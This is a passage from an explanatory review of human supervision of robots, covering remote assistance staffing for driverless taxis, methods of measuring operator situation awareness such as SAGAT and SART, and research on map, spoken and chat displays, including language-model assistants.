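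The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots lost kept rising with team size. The score was therefore highest with four to six robots, and fell with eight. People with eight robots could have avoided this drop by leaving two outside. Three did use fewer robots, but most sent too many in, and in the last minute had to order some out before those robots had collected anything. The screen already flagged robots that needed help or were in danger of being left behind, so a lack of warning was not the whole problem.

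Crandall and colleagues' model of such teams includes the time people spend working out which robot to help next. A robot's condition can also change in this model, both while it is alone and while it is getting help, which the simple formula leaves out.

### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are now testing on a large scale how many robots a small staff can support. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help driverless vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can give information and advice but cannot drive the trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is meant to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

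At Waymo, the largest of these services, a car sends a request when its software finds a situation ambiguous. The system matches the request with someone from a pool of staff who is free and has the right training. That person answers, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. The car keeps working on the problem meanwhile, and Waymo told Markey that the vast majority of requests resolve themselves before anyone answers. Tesla's software similarly assigns staff to requests in a queue. As a last resort, Tesla's staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

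Waymo's staff respond to requests from cars instead of watching particular cars for problems, so they avoid long, uneventful monitoring. But the car's software has to detect that it needs help, and if it is wrong with high confidence, it may send no request. The person who answers a request also hasn't been following that car, so they have to work out its situation from scratch.

What the staff see therefore matters. Zoox shows its staff what the car detects by sight and sound and its next planned action, which helps them judge what the car is doing as well as its surroundings. They may assess the scene or suggest a path for the car. At Waymo, the tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way round an obstacle.

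As of 17 February 2026, Waymo (2026) had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles for each assistant. This ratio is not a measured fan-out, because no assistant is responsible for a fixed set of 43 cars and some cars are off the road at any given time. As a rough illustration using the formula, if each request took an assistant 20 seconds, including the time to understand the scene, each car would have to go 14 minutes between requests (42 × 20 seconds), and longer if the assistants were to have any slack.

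Outsiders cannot check whether the cars do this. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that Waymo kept its working ratio confidential and that all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene. The report also discusses transmission delay at length. At Waymo, the one-way delay is typically 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for staff in the Philippines. That delay would matter if staff were steering, but when a car is stopped and waiting for an answer, an extra tenth of a second matters much less than the seconds a person needs to understand the scene.

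The report also found no federal standards for this work. California updated its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to a California State Assembly (2026) background paper. The updated rules include licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

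#### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, without a crash, while the stop arms were still out.

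The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer. The assistant may have missed the signals, misunderstood the picture or pressed the wrong button. But the car had correctly stopped before the assistant advised it, and made its error afterwards. Markey's office argues, correctly in this case, that this casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice.

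#### When many cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in requests created a backlog.

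Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first hours went fairly smoothly. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Over the 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside assistance. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car after the rest. The total overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights, because it includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers. It still shows how a staffing level that works on a normal day can fail when one event makes many cars need the same help.

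Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are, and will bring in more people or reduce the number of available taxis if necessary. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. This lengthens neglect time in the formula when many cars would otherwise need help at once.

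Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to another problem in images from that evening, which showed some robotaxis blocking others. An assistant who handles one car's request at a time may not realise that the car cannot move until someone frees the one in front.

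## How is an operator's awareness measured?

An operator who brings a robot safely out of a collapsed building may have known where it was throughout or found the exit by luck. To measure awareness, researchers question operators, record what they say, test their memory of the site, or infer their awareness from how well they did the task. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, lists 38 measurement tools and finds little evidence on how well most of them work.

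The examples below assume one person driving one robot through an office building.

| Method | Sample question or score | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze-and-ask test (SAGAT) | With the screen blank: "Which way was the robot facing?" | What the operator has in mind at that moment |
| Question during the task (SPAM) | With the screen visible: "Is the battery above half?" Correct after 2 seconds | Whether the operator knows, or can quickly find out |
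| Self-rating (SART) | "How familiar was the situation, from 1 to 7?" | How aware the operator felt |
| Coding of speech | "Have we been in here before?", coded as a question about location | What the operator is thinking about or unsure of |
| Sketch map | Four of five rooms drawn in the right order | What the operator remembers of the layout |
| Return to a place | "Drive back to the second victim": one wrong turn | Whether the operator can use that knowledge |
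| Task performance | Three collisions in ten minutes | The combined result of operator, display and robot |

### Freezing the task

The best-tested method is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley introduced in 1988. Researchers list what an operator must know to make each decision in a task and turn the list into questions. They then run the task in a simulator, freeze it at moments the operator cannot predict, blank the screen and ask the questions. They check the answers against the simulator's record, such as which way the robot was facing, so the score does not depend on how confident the operator feels.

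*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze, leaving three to six minutes between freezes, and asking about 10 to 15 questions each time. It also advises against combining the scores for perception, comprehension and projection. If there were equal numbers of perception and projection questions, an operator who got every perception question right and every projection question wrong would have the same combined score as one who got half of each right.

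SAGAT can underrate an operator who relies on the screen. Someone who glances at the battery gauge whenever they need it may not remember the figure once the screen goes blank. The method can also overrate people, because a guesser gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, and operators can infer from the questions at one freeze what to watch before the next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods raised a broader objection in 1995, arguing that halting a simulation to ask questions may disturb the awareness that researchers want to measure.

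Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 243 studies and reported a sensitivity of 94% for SAGAT, meaning the share of studies in which it detected a difference in awareness that researchers had reason to expect. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, that figure covers the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, and the figure for all 152 was 85.5%. The freezes did no detectable harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that tested for it. This only partly answers Sarter and Woods's objection, because awareness could change without affecting performance or workload.

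Endsley invented SAGAT, and the evidence for its validity in the 2026 review comes largely from her own analyses. This is less of a worry because many other researchers ran the underlying studies.

### Asking while the task continues

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator accepts each question when ready and answers with the screen still visible. Researchers record whether the answer is right and how long it takes. An operator who knows where the battery gauge is and can read it in a second is well informed in practice, even without having memorised the figure. The questions can also be part of the exercise, for example if someone playing the incident commander asks them over the radio. This makes them usable at real sites, where researchers can't pause events to ask questions.

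With SPAM, a busy operator answers slowly regardless of what they know. An operator who puts off questions until things are quiet also avoids being tested when awareness is most likely to fail. Endsley found a sensitivity of only 64% for SPAM, and the questions interfered with the work in 40% of the studies examined. SPAM still predicted performance as well as SAGAT did.

Sensors on the operator's body avoid interruptions. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity in people who also took SAGAT tests, to see whether these recordings could replace the freezes. Eye tracking is more common, but it shows only where someone looked. They may have misread a gauge or been thinking about something else.

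### Why operators misjudge their own awareness

The most widely used self-rating is SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. After the task, people rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation (D), such as how complex it was. Four concern the attention they had available (S), and three concern their understanding (U), such as how good their information was. The score is:

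SART = U − (D − S)

SART scores can range from −14 to 46. An operator whose ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 20 for available attention and 12 for demands scores 15 − (12 − 20) = 23. If the next building is more complicated and demands rise to 18, the score drops to 17, although the operator reports understanding the situation just as well. A score can therefore fall just because the task was harder.

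Operators rating their own awareness cannot take into account what they have not noticed. An operator who never saw the staircase behind the robot has no reason to give a lower rating. The result of the task also affects the ratings, because someone who has just found a victim tends to look back on the search more favourably than someone who has not.

Most studies that used both SART and SAGAT found no significant correlation between them. *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, compared a freeze test, self-ratings and interviews about critical incidents in a military planning task. Scores from the three methods did not correlate significantly with one another, and only the freeze test scores correlated with performance.

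Sulistyawati, Wickens and Chui (2011), in *Prediction in Situation Awareness*, gave SAGAT questions to 16 fighter pilots in a combat simulation and asked how confident they were in their answers. The pilots were least accurate and most overconfident on questions about what would happen next. If robot operators are similar, their self-ratings would be least reliable for predictions, where a mistake can send the robot over an edge.

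Confidence is still worth measuring, because an operator who is right about the robot's position but unsure of it may waste minutes checking.

Measuring how present operators feel doesn't replace testing their awareness either. In *The Utility of Measures of Attention and Situation Awareness for Quantifying Telepresence*, Riley (2001) had 24 people use a simulated rover to find and dispose of mines. Task difficulty, people's general tendency to become immersed and their attention to battery warnings helped explain how present they felt. Their SAGAT scores did not, though a study this small could easily have missed a weak relationship.

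### What operators say and remember

Rescue workers talk as they search, so researchers can study their awareness without questioning them. In *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, Burke, Murphy and colleagues film the operator and the robot's camera view together. Trained raters then classify each statement by speaker and listener, topic, grammatical form and purpose. If an operator asks a teammate "Is that the same doorway?", the raters might classify it as a question about the robot's location, asked to get information. Burke's percentages from the Miami exercise came from this kind of coding. Drury, Keyes and Yanco sort remarks by the five kinds of awareness.

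The purpose of a statement matters as much as its topic. "We're back at the stairs" and "I've no idea where we are" both concern location, but only the second expresses uncertainty. Even careful coding can't show whether a silent operator is lost or has nothing to report. A confident but wrong statement looks like good awareness unless the raters check it against the robot's actual position.

A sketch map tests what the operator remembers about the place. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, mention a rescue study in which people sketched locations after the experiment, but note that the study used no standard measure of awareness. Without a common scoring method, sketches from different studies are hard to compare. Some people also draw badly, and someone who saw a floor plan on screen may reproduce it without knowing where the robot was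 on it.

Asking the operator to drive back to a place avoids the drawing problem, but the result then also depends on steering and on what the display shows. If the map shows the robot's track as a line, an operator can follow it back without remembering any turns. That is a good reason to buy the display, but a successful return then doesn't show that the operator understood the building.

### Why fewer collisions may not mean better awareness

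Collisions, completion times and victims found are easy to record and matter in themselves, but they are poor measures of awareness because so much else affects them. A robot that stops automatically before a wall will have few collisions even if its operator isn't paying attention. A view from behind the robot may show the gap on either side clearly enough for an operator to steer through a door without knowing which room it leads to. In the maze experiment by Zaman and colleagues, the robot touched the walls less often with head-guided cameras, but this may mean only that it was easier to steer.

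Some performance measures come closer to measuring awareness. In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues suggest dividing the time an operator takes to help a robot into the time needed to (1) deliver the request to the operator, (2) notice it, (3) understand the situation and plan a response, and (4) carry out the response. Suppose these take 1, 8, 12 and 4 seconds. A louder alarm that cuts the second part to 3 seconds reduces the total from 25 seconds to 20, but the operator still needs 12 seconds to understand the situation and plan a response. Only a drop in those 12 seconds would suggest that the display helps with awareness.

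People can also be well informed and still perform badly. Wattearachchi and colleagues describe a study in which pilots in a new fighter aircraft had better awareness but did no better on their missions, partly because they had not adapted their tactics to what they now knew.

Researchers disagree about how closely awareness and performance are linked. Endsley's meta-analysis reported strong correlations between them, but Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, pointed out that she had averaged only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. She also scored a paper with ten correlations as fully predictive if just one of them was significant. When Bakdash and colleagues averaged all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. This is a convincing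 objection to the claims about predicting performance, but it does not test the sensitivity figures.

In a larger analysis of 678 results from 77 papers, Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. Differences in awareness scores therefore account for about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26²). The plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so the link may be fairly strong in one task and absent in another. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association as moderate. Testing whether a display improves both awareness and performance requires measuring both.

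### Workload is a different thing

The NASA-TLX questionnaire asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did, but it doesn't test whether they knew what was going on. A typical question is "How mentally demanding was the task?", answered on a scale from 0 to 100.

A display that reduces workload sometimes leaves people with more attention for the situation, as designers often hope. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But 30% of the participants showed no correlation between awareness and either of the two workload measures, and another 50% showed a correlation with only one of them.

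Workload can also fall because the operator has stopped following events. Onnasch and colleagues found that both workload and awareness tended to fall as automation increased. A supervisor who has had nothing to do for an hour may report very low workload on the NASA-TLX and not know which floor the robot is on.

### Staged events in a room shared with a robot

In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) tested awareness by staging events that participants ought to notice. Thirty people took part, one at a time, in a mock search in a cluttered room of about 9 by 7 metres. A researcher steered a four-legged robot along a fixed route from table to table, and the robot appeared to scan each one for places that needed help. Participants walked to the tables it had marked and did a word puzzle at each.

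For half of the participants, see-through augmented reality glasses drew graphics over the room. A red sphere marked the robot even when furniture hid it, arrows on the floor showed the next 4.5 metres of its route, and a small map sat in the corner of the view. The other half had the same information on a phone map, but also wore the glasses so that the researchers could track their eyes and block their view in the same way.

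The researchers froze the task three times. The first freeze came just after a remote-controlled car had shot out from behind a table. The second came as the participant approached a table at head height, with the robot in the other half of the room. The third came after someone had walked in looking at a phone. Each freeze brought six questions, and at the first they were roughly these:

| Level | About the room | About the robot |
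|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which way was the car moving? | Where was the robot in relation to you? |
| Comprehension | Was the car heading for your path? | Was the robot getting closer or farther away? |
| Projection | Would the car pass in front of you or behind you? | Could the robot hit you if you stood still? |

The glasses helped people perceive the robot, but the advantage was clear on only one question. At the first freeze, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The glasses did not improve comprehension or projection, and none of the nine questions about the room showed a significant difference. Workload, usability and walking time did not differ significantly either.

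Eye tracking suggests why. Both groups looked at the room itself for about 30% of their viewing time. People with phones spent 65% on the phone, while people with glasses spent 35% on the small map and another 28% on the graphics drawn over the room.

People with glasses nevertheless felt somewhat better informed. They agreed less strongly that the display distracted them from their surroundings and were slightly more confident of noticing unexpected changes, though both differences were borderline at most. If Qu and colleagues had relied on these ratings, they might have concluded that the glasses improved awareness of the room.

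Even the gain in perceiving the robot needs confirmation. Qu and colleagues tested the same kind of question at all three freezes, and the result for the first has a p-value of 0.02. A standard correction for three tests would require a value below about 0.017. However, a combined analysis of all the answers also suggests a gain, and the other two freezes were poor tests of this kind of awareness. The question at the second was easy, and at the third the robot was close enough to hear.

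The participants were in the same room as the robot, so they could hear it, sometimes see it directly, and turn their heads to look for hazards, none of which a remote operator can do. The experiment is therefore more useful for deciding how to test awareness than for choosing a display for remote operators.

### Two measures of awareness in a swarm search

Wattearachchi and colleagues designed their questions and display from the same list of what the operator needed to know. For example, to meet the goal of keeping the robots safe, the operator had to perceive where the hazards were, understand where most losses were occurring, and anticipate how many robots were about to be lost.

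In one experiment, 31 people used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots could find it on their own by following a signal that became four times as strong whenever the distance halved. They could not detect the hazards that put them out of action. The operator learned of the hazards from text messages, marked the dangerous squares on a map, and could push nearby robots by swiping the screen.

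The hazards were scattered, moving or spreading, depending on the task. Each task lasted five minutes and included two freezes with 14 SAGAT questions each. Participants answered some of the questions by marking squares on a grid, and they could answer "I don't know", which reduced guessing. A SART questionnaire followed. Everyone did all three tasks and then repeated them in a different order.

The main measure of performance was the distance from the target to the average position of the robots still working. With scattered hazards, the median distance fell from 7.8 on the first attempt to 2.5 on the second. With moving hazards it rose from 2.4 to 9.5, and with spreading hazards it did not change significantly. Overall SAGAT and SART scores did not change significantly in any task. Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that people could learn the interface, but performance improved in only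 one of three tasks and got worse in another.

On the second attempt, people with higher SAGAT scores tended to get the robots closer to the target. The correlation with distance was −0.64 for perception, −0.60 for projection and −0.32 for comprehension. SART scores were also related to performance. Using both measures seems reasonable, since a person's tested knowledge and their own impression may each help predict how well they will do.

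However, the correlations probably look stronger than they should. Wattearachchi and colleagues concentrated on the second attempt partly because it had produced more significant correlations, which is a milder form of the selection that Bakdash and colleagues criticised. A five-minute task with two freezes is also too short for the recommended three-minute wait and three-minute gap. The main performance measure ignores lost robots, so an operator who lost 19 and got the last one to the target would have a perfect score, even though the operator's main job was to prevent losses.

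### A checklist for reading an interface study

- What did people use for comparison? A new display can easily beat jerky video with no map, and might lose to sharp video with a good one. Qu and colleagues modelled their phone map on ordinary navigation apps, which made it a serious competitor.
- Did both displays carry the same information? If only the 3D view includes laser measurements of the walls, the experiment may show that lasers are useful and reveal little about 3D views.
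- Who took part? Experienced operators may have learned to get more out of video than students can, so students may gain more from a new display. Steinfeld and colleagues recommend recruiting people with a wide range of knowledge and experience, because many of the people who will use robots are not roboticists.
- How much did the robot do by itself? A display that helps someone steer through a doorway may be of little use to a supervisor who only sets destinations, and a robot that avoids walls by itself can hide the faults of either display.
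- Was the robot real or simulated? A simulator can supply the robot's exact position and deliver every picture on time. A real robot's map may drift, and its radio link adds delays, which can distort the comparison if one display suffers from them more than the other.

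## Why show a robot's situation in pictures and not in words?

Two displays can show the same information but require very different amounts of work from the operator. Suppose a supervisor's screen lists the positions of five robots, in metres east and north of one corner of a building: A at (2,2), B at (9,5), C at (4,7), D at (6,1) and E at (8,9). A task comes up at (6,6), and the supervisor wants to send the nearest robot.

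With only the list, the supervisor has to work out five distances. For C, the sum is √((6 − 4)² + (6 − 7)²) = √5, or about 2.2 metres. The other four are farther away, so C looks like the right choice. Here is the same floor as a map, with T for the task and # for a wall:

```
10 . . . . # . . . .
 9 . . . . # . . E .
 8 . . . . # . . . .
 7 . . . C # . . . .
 6 . . . . # T . . .
 5 . . . . # . . . B
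 4 . . . . # . . . .
 3 . . . . # . . . .
 2 . A . . . . . . .
 1 . . . . . D . . .
   1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
```

C is on the wrong side of the wall. It would have to drive round the southern end, which makes its route the longest of the five:

| Robot | Straight-line distance | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7 m | 6.3 m |
| B | 3.2 m | 3.2 m |
| C | 2.2 m | 7.3 m |
| D | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| E | 3.6 m | 3.6 m |

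On the map, a supervisor can rule out robots A, C and D without calculating anything. Choosing between B and E is harder because their routes differ by less than half a metre, but a number next to each robot would make the choice clear.

Software could also calculate the distances and display "B is nearest". That is quicker to read than the map, but the map also helps with questions nobody programmed the software to answer, such as whether B would get in E's way.

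### The same information, but more searching

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two ways displays can be equivalent. Two displays are informationally equivalent if a person could work out everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other.

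The list of robots fails the first test because it leaves out the wall. Adding "wall from (5,3) to (5,10)" would give the list the same facts as the map, but the two would still not be computationally equivalent, because a supervisor using the list would have to check whether each robot's path crosses the wall.

One reason to use pictures is that they require less searching. Text presents items in sequence, so related items may be far apart. For example, a log may record at 14:02 that robot 3 has entered corridor B and, forty messages later, that there is water in corridor B. The operator has to remember or find the first message to see that the second one matters. A map shows the robot and the water in the same place.

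Larkin and Simon estimated how much searching a diagram saves, using a mechanics problem with three pulleys, two weights and several ropes. They first wrote the problem as a list of short statements and found that a simple program would have to check 138 of them to solve it. When they indexed the statements by location, as a diagram does, the program could move from each object to one connected to it with almost no searching. Both versions needed the same seven steps of reasoning.

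Diagrams also make some patterns easier to recognise. People readily see a smooth curve or a peak in plotted points, but not in a table of the same coordinates. A supervisor might similarly notice on a map that three robots are converging on one door, or that two robots have left a gap between the areas they searched.

Larkin and Simon counted a model's operations and did not time people. The count of 138 also depends on the program reading the list in order, and a well-sorted list or a search box would reduce it. *External Cognition*, a critical review of how graphics help people think, quotes a 1992 complaint that "no one has a clear idea of the cognitive processes" by which pictures help readers understand text. The review extends this complaint to problem-solving with graphics generally.

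Larkin and Simon wrote in their title that a diagram is only "sometimes" worth ten thousand words. A diagram helps only if it groups the information a person needs to use at the same time, and if the person knows how to read it. A chess beginner, for example, may not recognize that some empty squares form an open file. Similarly, an experienced searcher might see from the robots' tracks that nobody has looked behind the stairs, while a newcomer sees only lines.

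### Turning the picture round

A picture can make extra work for the operator if it shows the scene from a different direction than the operator needs. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, measured how long people take to match two views. Eight people each looked at 1,600 pairs of drawings of objects made from ten cubes and decided whether each pair showed the same shape from different angles or two mirror-image shapes.

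When the shapes matched, people took about one second if both objects faced the same way. The time rose steadily with the angle between the objects, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees. Participants said they imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and their times suggest they did this at roughly 60 degrees per second.

A robot's operator has a similar problem when the robot drives south and the map has north at the top. A door on the right of the camera picture is then to the left of the robot's position on the map. If the operator mentally rotates one view at 60 degrees per second, matching it to the other would take three seconds. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel three metres in that time.

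Real operators may well be faster than that. Shepard and Metzler chose unfamiliar shapes and mirror images to stop people from using shortcuts, but an operator can learn to swap left and right when the robot drives south. No such simple rule works for an angle of 130 degrees. The experiment gives good reason to expect that misaligned views slow operators down, and so to give displays a common frame of reference, but it does not measure how many seconds a robot's operator would lose.

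### What competes for attention, and what belongs together

According to Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, how much two tasks interfere depends partly on whether they use the same mental resources. His multiple resource theory makes four distinctions:

- perceiving and thinking, as opposed to choosing and carrying out an action
- spatial material, as opposed to words
- seeing, as opposed to hearing
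- within vision, looking at detail, as opposed to sensing movement and orientation across the whole field of view

Wickens turns this into a rough score for interference. Each of the two tasks gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The score rises by one point for each of the four distinctions on which the tasks overlap, so the total ranges from 0 to 8.

Suppose an operator is searching a video picture for a victim, which is difficult, when some easily understood news arrives about another robot. The score depends on the form of the news:

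| Form of the news | Difficulty | Overlap with the search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A symbol changes position on a map | 2 + 1 | 4: perception, spatial material, vision, detail | 7 |
| A typed sentence | 2 + 1 | 3: perception, vision, detail | 6 |
| A spoken sentence | 2 + 1 | 1: perception | 4 |

By this reasoning, a map is the worst of the three for giving new information to someone who is busy looking at something else, though it may be the best for understanding the situation afterwards.

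Wickens reports a test of a similar model in a driving simulator, where people did a second task in nine conditions. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the second task disrupted drivers' reactions to hazards. It poorly predicted how well they stayed in their lane, partly because drivers prioritized this over the other task.

The theory matters mainly when two tasks together demand more than a person can give. Speech can also pull attention away from something more urgent, and the score does not include this effect.

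*Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989) explains a related idea, the proximity compatibility principle: information that people must combine should be close together on a display, and information they need on its own should be more separate. "Close" can mean near in space, similar in colour or part of the same object. For example, a pilot's attitude indicator uses a single moving horizon to show both pitch and bank, because pilots need both to make a level turn.

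A supervisor has to combine a robot's battery charge with its distance from the exit to know whether it can get back. A designer could therefore shade the area on the map that the robot can still reach and return from. A technician who only wants the voltage of one battery would be better off with a separate gauge.

Andre and Wickens tested the principle in three experiments on aircraft instruments. People either predicted whether the aircraft would stall, which meant combining several readings, or recalled a single reading. Colour had the effects the principle predicts, but distance did not. In both tasks, the distance between relevant and irrelevant instruments mattered most. If the same holds for robots, putting every robot's battery level, speed and task next to it on a crowded map could do more harm than good.

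### Where words do better

Suppose robot 3 is standing at a closed door. A map can show that it is there, but a supervisor may also want to know things that are hard to draw:

| What the supervisor wants to know | An answer in words | What the map might show |
|---|---|---|
| An exact value | "31% charge left; the way back takes 27%" | A battery symbol about a third full |
| A reason | "Waiting because the door is closed" | A robot beside a door |
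| A condition | "Will turn back if the door is still closed at 14:20" | A planned route through the door |
| A past event | "Tried the east stairs at 14:05 and slipped twice" | A track that ends at the stairs |

Operators most need to know a robot's reasons when it does something unexpected. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) give an example from MIRIAM, a chat system developed at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh with the company SeeByte for supervising underwater vehicles. An operator who asks "Why are you spiralling up?" learns that the vehicle is spiralling up to get a GPS fix. A map could show the spiral but still leave the operator wondering whether the vehicle had a fault.

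Sound is useful for alerts. *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation* (Han, Norton and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which army platoon leaders reacted fastest to alerts they heard and slowest to alerts they saw. But in another experiment the paper cites, people performed worse when they received cues by sight, sound and touch together.

### Tests with people operating robots

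Larkin and Simon, Shepard and Metzler, and Andre and Wickens did not study robots, so applying their findings to robot displays is an inference. The few direct tests give it only limited support.

Han and colleagues tested multiple resource theory on 11 people, eight of them first responders. Participants drove a robot through a course of rooms and hallways covering about 92 square metres and looked for four hidden "threats". A yellow line on the screen or a ping in their headphones indicated the direction of a nearby threat. Meanwhile, they remembered and repeated sequences of five directions, which they either read or heard. According to the theory, people should have done best when one task used their eyes and the other their ears.

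Han and colleagues found no significant difference in workload, collisions, threats found or the time to clear the course, which averaged about eight minutes with every arrangement. This is weak evidence against the theory, because eleven people are too few to reveal a modest effect. Most of them also found all four threats, so the task may not have overloaded them enough for the theory to apply. The study does show that moving information from the screen to the headphones doesn't guarantee a noticeable improvement.

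*How are your robot friends doing?* (Seo, Young and Irani, 2020) compared ways of showing the condition of other robots in a team. In five small pilot studies with a total of 41 people, participants drove a real robot in another room while keeping track of one or two simulated teammates. A small picture of each teammate showed its connection, battery, damage and messages. The researchers added two-word labels, icons, or a face that summed up the robot's condition, such as a happy face when all was well. They paused the task to test recall of the teammates' condition, much as SAGAT does.

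People's recall did not differ significantly between words, icons and faces, but in the first pilot, 10 of the 15 participants preferred icons or faces and five preferred words. Many found the faces unclear, probably because an unhappy face doesn't show whether the robot has a flat battery or a broken wheel.

The recall test also had problems, with people scoring below chance on one version of the questions. Seo and colleagues report that people felt they performed better with faces than with words, but the averages (7.9 for unanimated faces and 5.5 for words) indicate the opposite on their stated scale, where lower is better.

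These results are consistent with Larkin and Simon's argument, because the labels were short, coloured and fixed beside the picture of the robot they described, so people could find them by location. In Larkin and Simon's terms, such labels are part of a diagram. Comparing labels on a map with the same words in a list would test their argument.

*Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) provides the most relevant evidence in favour of words. The researchers added MIRIAM's chat window to SeeTrack, a commercial display with a map and a table of vehicle status. The 16 participants, who had all helped develop SeeTrack and worked for its maker, followed one simulated underwater vehicle at eight times normal speed. The researchers occasionally paused the mission to ask questions, eight in total, such as how much of the mission was complete and whether the battery would last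 to the recovery point. After each answer, participants said where they had got it.

On average, participants answered 85% of the questions correctly. They used the chat for 6.3 of the eight answers and SeeTrack for 3.9, sometimes using both for the same answer. Chat use had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of correct answers, after the researchers adjusted for how much people like to think in spatial images. For SeeTrack use, the correlation was −0.58.

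Robb and colleagues conclude that adding chat can improve awareness over graphics alone, but their study cannot establish this because everyone had both displays and chose which to use. The chat may have helped, or the people who knew most about the mission may also have known what to ask. Questions about percentages and battery life also favour text, and nobody had to compare positions because there was only one vehicle. A question about which of five vehicles was nearest to a task might have led more people to use the map.

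Still, people who had helped to build the map display turned to the chat surprisingly often. Several praised the fault warnings or the ease of getting information, though one thought the updates came too often, possibly because the mission was running so fast. Another wanted positions mentioned in the chat to be linked to the map. The system responded appropriately to 79% of what people typed, or 86% excluding spelling mistakes and questions beyond its scope.

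### Assistants built on language models

MIRIAM followed fixed rules, and some participants struggled to find wording it recognized. Assistants built on large language models can handle much more varied questions, so chat is a stronger alternative to graphics than it was in 2018.

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either such an assistant or a dashboard of charts and tables for three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. The assistant reduced perceived workload overall and made people faster at the less demanding tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither consistently made people more accurate, and people did not prefer the assistant as the only basis for later decisions.

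This fits Larkin and Simon's argument reasonably well, since a complex task requires people to compare more pieces of information, and a conversation presents them one after another. But the dashboard did not make people consistently more accurate, so these results don't show that it was better for hard tasks. The participants also worked with data that stayed the same during each task, whereas a robot's supervisor has to notice changes. Novelty may also have helped the assistant. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that the appeal of natural language could fade as people mastered a graphical interface.

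Some developers already use chat to supervise several robots. In *HMCF* (2025), the user types a task into a group chat with the robots, and the same window shows their replies, problems and any reassignment of tasks. Chat is convenient for giving instructions and asking for reasons. But the messages are arranged by time, so a supervisor who wants to know which robots are near a blocked corridor may have to ask, or work it out from several messages.

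Conversation also adds a new source of error, because the software can misinterpret a message. In *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, people reported information in ordinary language and then accepted or rejected the software's interpretation. The software was right 92% of the time, and some users accepted wrong interpretations. The researchers suspect that its accuracy made people complacent. A map could make such mistakes easier to catch. If an operator types "search the room by the stairs" and the wrong room lights up on the floor plan, they have a chance to notice before the robot sets off.

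## How does a navigable 3D view work?

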